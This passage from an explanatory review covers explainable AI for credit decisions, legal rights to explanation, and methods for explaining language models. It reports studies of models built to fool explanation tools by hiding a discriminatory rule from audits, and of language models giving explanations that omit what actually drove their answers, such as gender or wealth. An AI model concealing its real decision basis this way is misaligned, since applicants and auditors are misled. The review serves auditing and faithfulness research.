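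Feedback may also matter, because people who see the right answers can learn how reliable a model is without any explanation. Silva and colleagues showed the correct answer after every question, whereas Cau and Spano did so only during practice. Neither experiment tested the same explanations with and without feedback, so the effect of feedback remains unknown.

Studies also differ in when people see the advice. Cau and Spano showed it from the start, which can anchor people to the model's answer. Other researchers ask people to decide alone first, then let them revise their answer after seeing the advice. Cau and Spano report that deciding alone first can encourage more careful thought, but that some of the apparent improvement may come from people agreeing more with the model, including when it is wrong.

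Differences in format make the explanations hard to compare here too, as they did in the comprehension experiment by Xuan and colleagues. Silva and colleagues used sentences for counterfactuals and numbers for feature importance, and Cau and Spano used tables and bar charts. Röber and colleagues handled this better by randomly assigning people to see their explanations as sentences, tables or graphics. Haag suggests that the fit between the task and the way an explanation presents information is what matters. This is plausible, but almost any result could be attributed to good or poor fit afterwards, so researchers would need to predict which explanations fit a task before testing them.

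A lender can run its own test without waiting for this research. It can give its officers past applications whose outcomes it knows, show some officers the model's advice alone and others the advice with attributions or counterfactuals, and compare how often each group follows right and wrong advice. The main difficulty is that the lender knows the outcomes only of loans it granted, so the test can show whether explanations help officers catch bad approvals, but not whether they would help officers overrule a mistaken refusal like the one in the opening example.

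## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

A loan officer can overrule the model, but the applicant sees only the refusal and whatever explanation the lender gives. The applicant may only want to know why the model rejected the application. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* describes two further aims. An applicant seeking recourse wants a better decision next time, while one *contesting* the decision demands that the lender revoke it.

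The Shapley shares (−2 for income, −1.5 each for debt and time in the job) are a fair summary for an applicant who wants to understand the refusal, but they leave out the rule that connects debt to time in the job. A plot of the applicant's score against debt would show this rule, with one line for the applicant's current time in the job and another for two years or more.

An applicant seeking recourse needs a counterfactual or a plot that marks the approval threshold, because a share of −1.5 gives no target. None of the three families of explanation gives much help to an applicant who wants to contest the refusal. That person first needs to see the data the lender recorded, and then evidence that the refusal was a mistake.

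Preferences may also depend on who is asking. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report, describes a study that used clinical scenarios. In the study, doctors and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactuals. The drink-driving experiment by Warren and colleagues showed, though, that satisfaction is weak evidence of understanding. Patients who have just received a diagnosis may also want different things than people who are only imagining one.

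### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it does.

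A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should also receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that get the same value. The Court of Justice instead started from the right's main purpose, which is to let people give their view of a decision and contest it.

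| What the company provides | The Court's view |
| --- | --- |
| A complex formula, such as the algorithm | Not enough |
| A detailed description of every step | Not enough |
| The procedure and principles actually applied, in a form that shows which personal data the company used | Required, however complex the calculation |
| The extent to which different data would have led to a different result | An Austrian court could find this clear enough |

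The last row closely matches a counterfactual explanation. It also fits an individual curve with the approval threshold marked, which shows the result for every level of debt instead of just one. The Court didn't mention importance scores in its answer. These scores could help describe how a lender used someone's data, but they don't show how far the data would have to change.

The Court offered the explanation in the last row as one possibility and left the choice to the national court. A lender would be unwise to send only a single counterfactual, because "you would have been approved with €10,000 less debt" doesn't show that the model also used income, time in the job and the lack of a guarantor. The loan model is simple enough to describe fully in a few sentences, including the extra deduction for people new to their jobs. With an opaque model, the words "actually applied" matter more,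 because they suggest that a plausible account of some simpler model wouldn't be enough.

The GDPR right covers only solely automated decisions, although the Court ruled in 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if the lender gives it a determining role. The revised Consumer Credit Directive created a broader right, which applies whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026). Since 20 November 2026, applicants have been able to request a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view, and ask a person at the lender to review the decision.

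The third right is the *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* in Article 86 of the EU AI Act. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Most credit scoring systems count as high-risk. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A lender would therefore have to tell the applicant whether the score alone determined the decision or an officer also weighed other evidence, information that an explanation of the model can't provide. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

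FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the EU AI Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026, a date that a July 2026 amendment left unchanged. But the amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the Act's right to an explanation will in practice apply from the later date.

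Even then, Article 86 may not apply to every lender. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, exempts high-risk systems already in use before the later date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private lender that keeps its old model could therefore remain exempt from Article 86, though the GDPR and the credit directive would still apply.

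### What American law requires

The United States has no general right to an explanation, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders who refuse credit to give the principal reasons. It isn't enough to tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards.

In 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published circulars interpreting this duty to apply even when a lender claims its model is too complex to explain. The Bureau withdrew the circulars on 12 May 2025, but the statutory duty remains, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require companies there to explain consequential decisions.

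A list of principal reasons is a short importance ranking, so feature attribution suits the American duty better than it suits the European Court's example. The reasons depend on the reference the lender compares the applicant with. If the reference is somebody equally new to the job, time in the job drops off the list, and the applicant isn't told about the rule that doubled the deduction for debt. Lenders should therefore choose a reference in advance and keep to it, so that they can't pick the one that gives the most convenient reasons.

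### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

Several papers from 2026 question whether technical explanations can do what these laws intend. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) warns that in credit scoring, such explanations create a "regulatory fiction", in which lenders formally comply but applicants gain little. It argues for justifiable AI instead.

Even a perfect explanation of the loan model's two-year rule would not show that the rule is reasonable. The lender would also need evidence that people new to their jobs have more trouble repaying when they are in debt. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* assigns the work of justifying a model's rules to its developers and the organisations that use it, since applicants can't be expected to have the expertise. But a person who contests an individual decision has to find the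 error themselves.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation built by a different system, not the model itself. This is a good objection to LIME's fitted formula but a much weaker one to counterfactuals, because running the model can confirm them. The paper also repeats a 2017 argument that legal rights to explanation are weak because they don't require explanations to be faithful. That argument is harder to defend now that the Court has required companies to explain what they actually did.

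A more precise argument comes from Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They compare two decisions:

Decision the features justify: approve if P(repays | true features) > τ

Actual decision: approve if model's estimate(recorded features) > τ

Here τ is the lowest probability of repayment the lender will accept. The two can differ because the model's estimate or the recorded features are wrong. Even a decision that the features justify can be wrong about the individual, since some people with a low probability of repayment do repay.

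An explanation can reveal that a model makes mistakes on cases close to an applicant's without showing that the applicant's own decision is wrong. Suppose an applicant is one day short of two years in the job, and a counterfactual shows that the model would approve the same application tomorrow. One day can hardly change whether somebody will repay, so one of the two decisions must be wrong, but it could be tomorrow's approval rather than today's refusal. Similarly, LIME might show that asking for a *larger* loan would raise the applicant's chances. This suggests that the model's estimates are off somewhere near this applicant, but its estimate for this applicant could still be on the correct side of τ.

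Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors don't give sufficient grounds for overturning a decision, even when people combine them with common sense. They propose three kinds of evidence that would:

- **Incorrect data.** If the refused applicant really owes €10,000 and the lender recorded €20,000, the correct score is 6 and the model should have approved the loan.
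- **Conflicting models.** Suppose a second model, without the extra deduction for people new to their jobs, fits the lender's past cases equally well. It gives this applicant a 6, so the refusal depends on which of two equally good models the lender happened to choose.
- **Overruling evidence.** This could be the ten years of similar work that a loan officer might know about but the four features can't show.

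They argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to this evidence. The right to see incorrect data is the most straightforward, because the GDPR separately entitles people to the personal data a company holds about them. Conflicting models are much harder for an applicant to find, because finding them requires training other models on the lender's records. A regulator could do this, or the lender could do it before refusing anyone.

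*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* argues that counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find errors in the data. The smallest change that would get the refused applicant approved is one more year in the job, which gives them no reason to check the recorded debt. The paper proposes letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. An applicant who entered their actual debt of €10,000 and saw an approval would realise that the lender must have recorded a different figure. A copy of the recorded data at the top of the refusal letter would reveal the same error with less effort.

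### When advice to change fails

Advice is useless if it concerns something the person can't change, such as age. But a counterfactual that changes the applicant's age may still help them contest the decision, because it shows that the model used age. A lender that filters out such counterfactuals to make its advice more practical also removes this evidence. It would be better to filter the advice and separately list every feature the model used.

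More often, the change is possible but harder than the designer assumed. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, ran two studies of this, using imaginary loan refusals with five features: income, credit score, employment, education and loan amount. In the first, 20 online workers chose between two ways to get approved in each of 20 cases. One option was closer to the original application. The other was cheaper according to costs that the researchers had set for each kind of change:

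Cost = Σ wᵢ × |change in feature i| / range of feature i

where wᵢ is how hard they thought feature i was to change. People preferred the option with the lower cost in only 36.29% of cases, so the researchers' guesses did worse than tossing a coin. They preferred the closer option in 63.81%. One participant would rather have moved from the private sector to a government job than borrowed less, which the researchers hadn't expected. Two others both found the loan amount easiest to change, but one ranked the credit score second easiest, while the other ranked it hardest.

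The second study estimated each person's own costs. Its 41 participants each had two interviews of about an hour. In the first, they made 25 choices between pairs of changes, from which Choudhury and colleagues calculated a personal wᵢ for every feature. In the second, they chose between the closest option and the one with the lowest personal cost, and preferred the lowest-cost option 80.2% of the time.

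Participants also rejected changes beyond certain limits. One wouldn't consider raising a credit score above 780, because that would take years of on-time payments. Another couldn't imagine earning over 20% more without changing jobs. Rounding the numbers, for instance to an income of $5,500 a month instead of $5,257.29, didn't affect people's choices.

From these results, Choudhury and colleagues built a model in which people first discard any option that exceeds one of their limits and then choose the easiest of the rest. It predicted 27 of 32 choices, but they had developed it on the same data. They also recruited most participants through student mailing lists, personal contacts and social media, and none had to carry out the changes they chose. The evidence is still enough to show that a single set of difficulty ratings for everyone is a poor basis for advice. Few applicants would sit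 through 25 comparisons, but a lender could ask which changes are out of the question and then calculate its advice. Adding a guarantor has no defined distance, but it could be the refused applicant's easiest option if a parent is willing to act as one.

Advice can also expire. Suppose the lender raises the threshold from 6 to 6.5 while the applicant is acting on it.

| Change | New score | Threshold of 6 | Threshold of 6.5 |
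| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €10,000 more income | 6 | Approved | Refused |
| €10,000 less debt | 6 | Approved | Refused |
| One more year in the job | 6 | Approved | Refused |
| A guarantor | 7 | Approved | Approved |

The three smallest changes all fail because a search for the smallest change stops as soon as it reaches the threshold. Staying in the job for an extra year was the nearest counterfactual, but it is now the worst advice. It takes the longest, which gives the lender the most time to change the model, and waiting longer wouldn't help because the score stays at 6.

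A more robust search allows for future models:

minimise cost(x, x′), subject to f′(x′) ≥ t′ for every plausible future model f′ and threshold t′

If the threshold could be anything up to 6.5, the applicant would need to pay off €12,500 instead of €10,000, or combine the extra year in the job with paying off €5,000. The applicant would have to do this extra work even if the threshold never changes. The search also depends on a good guess at which future models are plausible, which the lender can make much better than the applicant. A fairer solution might be for the lender to honour its advice for a fixed period, so that the lender bears the cost of changing its own policy.

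That promise would be risky for the lender if the change improved the score without making repayment more likely. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that recourse is supposed to improve both. An applicant who pays off a recorded €10,000 debt by borrowing from a relative still owes as much as before, but the model approves the loan because the recorded debt has fallen. If many people do this, recorded debt becomes a worse predictor, and the next model may give it less weight. Advice that helps people repay is therefore also likely to stay valid for longer.

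### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

Applicants usually can't check whether an explanation is true. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Austrian court saw clear signs that the information CK had received was wrong, because it showed very good credit standing while the actual assessment had led to a refusal. The expert wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated in the six months before and after hers, so she could check them for consistency. The Court of Justice of the European Union required the agency to explain how it reached the actual result. It also ruled that a company claiming trade secrets, or protecting other people's data, must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

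The mismatch in CK's case may have had an innocent cause, but a company with something to hide could produce one deliberately. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) that this is possible even if an auditor runs the explanation software. LIME and SHAP both query the model with altered inputs, many of which look unlike any real case. A model that detects these inputs can apply a harmless rule to them and a discriminatory rule to real people, so the explanation describes only the harmless rule. Partial dependence plots have the same weakness. Xin, Hooker and Huang exploited it in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) by changing a model's outputs only for unrealistic combinations of features.

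An auditor can make this kind of deception harder by using altered cases that resemble real ones. Conditional sampling does this for SHAP, and accumulated local effects do it for plots. Comparing the model's outputs on real and altered applicants may also reveal that it treats them differently. The most direct defence is to examine decisions about real people, because the discriminatory rule must be applied to them to have any effect.

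Misleading people with counterfactuals takes a different trick, because running the model once would expose a false counterfactual. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues trained models so that, after a slight change to a person's data, the search for a counterfactual found advice that was much easier to follow. A lender could make this change only for a favoured group, while an auditor who used the original data would see similar advice for everyone. Each counterfactual would be valid, but some people would receive needlessly difficult ones.

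This works because a search that follows the gradient can stop at a counterfactual that is far from the nearest one. An exact search is immune. If D is the distance from an applicant to the nearest approval, and every feature may change, then for any two applicants a and b

|D(a) − D(b)| ≤ distance(a, b)

because a could first become identical to b and then follow b's route. Two nearly identical applicants must therefore have almost equally distant approvals. Where an exact search is too slow, an auditor can start the ordinary search from many random points and see whether it finds easier advice than the lender gave.

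*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) lists resistance to manipulation as one criterion for judging explanation methods. For an applicant, who runs the method matters at least as much. A regulator or court with access to the model can repeat the search, choose its own reference and test real cases, but the applicant cannot do any of this from a refusal letter.

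## Explaining language models

A language model reads a text and writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose a lender sends the model a letter with the refused applicant's details and asks whether to grant the loan. The model replies with a refusal and two paragraphs of reasons. The features are now words or passages, and to divide a score among them the lender must first define one, such as the share of replies that refuse the loan when it sends the same letter many times. The lender can also ask the model why it refused, but the model produces those reasons in the same way as any other text, so they may be plausible without being faithful.

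### Attention maps

A language model's attention components combine information from different words. Each component gives the words weights α that add up to 1, and computes

α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

where hᵢ is the list of numbers that represents word i. An *attention map* shows the weights as a heatmap or as lines joining two copies of the sentence. It's natural to assume that the words with the largest weights mattered most to the answer.

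Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this assumption on recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and were common then. For one negative film review, the map highlighted the word "waste", but they found a very different set of weights, concentrated on "was", that gave the same output. Randomly shuffling the original weights typically changed the output by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

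They also compared how attention and gradients rank the words. The average correlation between the two rankings was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset, where 1 means the same order. In simpler networks that represent each word separately, it was between 0.48 and 0.84. The correlation is probably lower in recurrent networks because they mix each word with its neighbours before computing attention, so a weight on "was" may partly be a weight on "waste".

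Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what we mean by an explanation, and that a fair test must consider the whole network. The alternative weights did badly on one of the tests they ran, so they concluded that the earlier work hadn't disproved the usefulness of attention. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why a developer who wants to know which words mattered would use attention when methods such as integrated gradients exist for that purpose.

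Attention may not help users even when it agrees with other importance scores. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) studied people's trust and reliance in tasks where attention and those scores correlate well, and concluded that attention can't serve as an explanation. An attention map accurately shows which words one component drew on, but not what effect they had on the answer. Current language models also have many of these components in each of dozens of layers, so a single map covers very little of the computation.

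### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* traces more of the route from the prompt to the answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how they make one at the AI company Anthropic:

1. Train a second network to imitate the layers of the language model that process each token separately. Like a sparse autoencoder, it breaks their activity into separate patterns.
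2. For one prompt, add a correction wherever the imitation differs from the original, and keep the original's attention weights fixed.
3. Draw each active pattern as a point, with arrows to the later patterns it affects.
4. Remove the points and arrows that have little influence on the next token.

The strength of an arrow from pattern s to pattern t is

activation of s × weight from s to t

Step 4 typically removes nine-tenths of the points, and the remaining points explain a fifth less of the behaviour than the full set did. Hundreds of points usually remain, so the researchers group patterns with similar meanings by hand.

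*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly answered "Austin". In the graph for this answer, patterns for "Dallas" activated patterns for "Texas", which combined with patterns for "capital" to produce "Austin". A more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" was also active.

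The graph describes the imitation, which may work differently from the original. Without corrections, the best imitation of a small 18-layer model matched that model's next token for only 50% of test prompts. The corrections guarantee the same output for the prompt being studied, but not the same internal steps. Lindsey and colleagues therefore intervened in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" patterns, the "Texas" patterns weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" patterns with "California" ones, taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

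These interventions are counterfactual tests inside the model, and they are good evidence that it uses Texas as an intermediate step. But Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They were judging their own results, and they add that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

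The graph also doesn't fully explain attention, because it shows what information moves between words but not why. In a graph for the acronym of an invented organisation, the word "National" seemed to have almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acted mainly by changing the attention weights, which the method holds fixed.

Each graph also explains only one token, so the lender would need hundreds to cover two paragraphs, but some graphs can show how a model prepares a longer passage. When Claude wrote one rhyming couplet, patterns for "rabbit" were active before it began the line that ended with that word, and suppressing them changed the likelihood of that ending. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for drawing these graphs for models whose weights anyone can download.

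### Scoring words and passages

The simplest way to score a word is to delete it, or mask it with a placeholder, and see how the answer changes. This can miss repeated information. If the applicant's letter mentions the debt twice, deleting either mention alone may not change the answer. Kernel SHAP avoids this problem by removing many combinations of words, but the remaining text may be ungrammatical and unlike the model's usual input.

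Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CafGa*, present a tool that lets users choose what to score:

1. The user writes a prompt and a rule that turns each reply into yes or no, such as "the reply contains 'no'".
2. The user divides the text into words, sentences or any other segments.
3. The tool removes random combinations of segments and collects ten replies to each altered text.
4. Kernel SHAP estimates each segment's share of the change in how often the rule is met.

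The standard SHAP software uses up to 2n + 2,048 altered texts for n segments. If each word is a segment, a 100-word letter could therefore take 2,248 texts and, at ten replies per text, 22,480 replies. If the user divides the same letter into five sentences, there are only 32 combinations, which take 320 replies.

Scoring larger segments takes less computation but is less precise. In one example, a model had to decide whether to recommend a restaurant that served only steak tartare to a customer who disliked raw meat. Scoring whole sentences picked out the two relevant ones. The user then split these into phrases, and "signature and only dish" was among those that scored highly. The explanation's score on a deletion and insertion test rose from 0.77 to 0.96. Boyle and colleagues say this confirmed that the model had reasoned correctly. It is better evidence that the answer depended on the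 right phrases than that the reasoning was correct, because the scores don't show how the model combined the phrases.

In the user study, ten people made explanations with CafGa. Four experts then compared some of these with explanations from two automatic methods, MExGen and PartitionSHAP, and chose the most helpful. They chose the human-made explanation 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. MExGen starts with large units of text and splits only the most important ones, which saves time but can miss important words in the others.

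The study was small and measured preference rather than understanding. People who choose their own segments may also produce explanations that match their expectations. Boyle and colleagues include the deletion and insertion test partly to guard against this.

### Changing one concept in the prompt

The lender could also change the time in the job from one year to two and give the model the letter again. If the model now approves the loan, but its explanation for the refusal mentioned only low income, that explanation was at best incomplete.

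*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a measure of faithfulness. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, the model chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time.

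For the full test, another language model lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The researchers collect 50 answers to each version and calculate

Effect of a concept = average difference between the answer probabilities before and after the edit

Faithfulness = correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations cite them

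The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference in probabilities and is zero when the edit leaves them unchanged. A model scores well if its explanations often cite concepts with large effects and rarely cite the others.

| Model | Questions about social bias | Medical questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Each score comes from only 30 questions, and the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the models could easily rank differently. The individual cases are more informative. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this couldn't be determined, and its explanations cited the ambiguity of the question. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, which left the question just as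 ambiguous, it often picked one of the men. The references to wealth had apparently made the model cautious, but its explanations never mentioned them.

These models are now old, and the edits can contain errors. Matton and colleagues also acknowledge that changing one concept at a time can miss the effect of correlated concepts. For instance, deleting an applicant's job title may have no effect if the letter also describes their work.

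In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) use edits to find explanations as well as to check them. In their system, CHIVE, one language model looks for unexpected behaviour in another model's replies, then runs 5 to 15 experiments with edited prompts to find the cause. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the errors. An investigation costs about $1 to $2 with Claude Opus, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper model. Karvonen and colleagues treat the measured effect of each edit as reliable, but not the written explanation that CHIVE draws from it.

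### Counterfactuals that models write about themselves

Asking a model for a counterfactual takes much less computation than searching for one. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Llama 3.3 70B. The models read short descriptions and made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a house would cost more than $1.5 million given its area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors.

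Each dataset contained every combination of a limited set of values, fewer than 2,000 in all. By running a model on all of them, the researchers could find the nearest counterfactual to every case. They then asked the model to change each case so that its own prediction would be different, and checked the result in a new conversation. For valid counterfactuals they measured

Excess distance = distance to the model's counterfactual − distance to the nearest valid one

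where the two most different cases in the dataset are a distance of 1 apart.

When the prompt simply asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave valid ones that changed the input much more than necessary. All of o3's counterfactuals were valid, but 46% of those for houses that had to cross the $1.5 million mark had every feature at its largest possible value. A loan applicant would learn just as little from being told that a millionaire with no debts would be approved.

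When the prompt asked for the smallest possible change, the models tended to change too little. On the income data, the average share of valid counterfactuals fell from 97% to 36%, and o3's share under this prompt was about 40%. The table shows o3's results under both prompts.

| Dataset | Excess distance, any change | Excess distance, smallest change | Found the nearest, any change | Found the nearest, smallest change |
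| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 0.16 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 26.2% |
| House prices | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0% | 23.9% |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0% | 17.5% |

The small distances in the third column cover only the valid counterfactuals, which were a minority. No model found the nearest counterfactual in more than 32% of cases on any dataset. Inconsistent predictions don't explain the failures. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3, 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals remained invalid under every wording.

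Nobody appears to have repeated this distance test on 2026 models. The closest follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), tested ten older open models on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. Larger models did much better. On film reviews, the share of valid counterfactuals rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest. The edited texts usually stayed close to the originals, but the study couldn't show how close the edits were to the smallest change that would work, because nobody can list every possible film review.

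Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to name the words that had caused its prediction and then change only those. The edits more closely matched the words that human annotators had marked. Averaged over all models and both tasks, 63% of the counterfactuals were valid, compared with 62% for a plain request. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that naming the words first made the counterfactuals less faithful, but their results show only that it was less effective than keeping the original prediction in the conversation.

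### Comparing the explanations

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations that models write about themselves with explanations computed by changing the input. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 decided whether two records described the same thing, such as a camera listed by two shops. Each model also scored the importance of the features and wrote a counterfactual. The computed scores and counterfactuals were significantly more trustworthy on tests of feature removal and validity, but they needed many more runs of the model.

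The models' importance scores also did not match their own counterfactuals. Only 32% to 37% of the record fields changed by ChatGPT-5's counterfactuals were among those it had scored as most important. For individual words, the overlap was 5% or less for every model. Both explanations could still be correct, as in the loan example. More worryingly, the importance rankings often changed with the wording of the prompt. Teofili and colleagues suggest using the model's own explanations only to decide which features to test, which reduced the processing needed for the computed explanations by up to 90%.

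It is much less clear whether any of this helps people predict what a language model will do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, with and without its explanation of an earlier answer. Accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference that could easily be chance with about 700 predictions in each condition. People's average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

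Most other studies use a language model as the predictor. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* gave GPT-5-mini a passage, a question and another model's answer, and asked it to predict that model's answer to a second question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to GPT-5-mini's accuracy, averaged over three models.

| Explanation | Gain |
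| --- | --- |
| Most important word or phrase | −0.3 |
| Most important sentence | +13.8 |
| Reasons written after the answer | +3.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | +21.5 |

The choice of unit again made a large difference. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but much of its benefit came from information about the passage. Llama 3's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama 3 and still added 18.2 points when GPT-5-mini predicted the other two models.

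A larger study found something similar. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested the explanations of 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, predicted the answers for similar cases. The researchers measured

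Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain was between 11% and 37%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes. When Mayne and colleagues substituted an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. They take this difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack, but it also means that most of the gain didn't depend on such knowledge.

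In 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For instance, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was avoiding active intervention. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve.

Results obtained with models as predictors may not apply to people. When Hong and Roth gave a language model the same task as their participants, its predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time, even though each question had two possible answers.

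Pictures and descriptions of a model's internal activity have done worse on this kind of test. Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. It did no better with three tools for reading internal activity, including sparse autoencoders, than with the conversation alone. The tools usually detected both the edited concept and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. The study didn't include attribution graphs, which are designed to show such connections.

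No study seems to have directly compared attribution graphs, passage scores and counterfactuals on the same answers, either for faithfulness or for how well people predict the model. CHIVE's edits would suit such a test because each has a measured effect. Researchers could give each kind of explanation to a different group of people, give another group only the conversation, and ask everyone which edits would change the answer.
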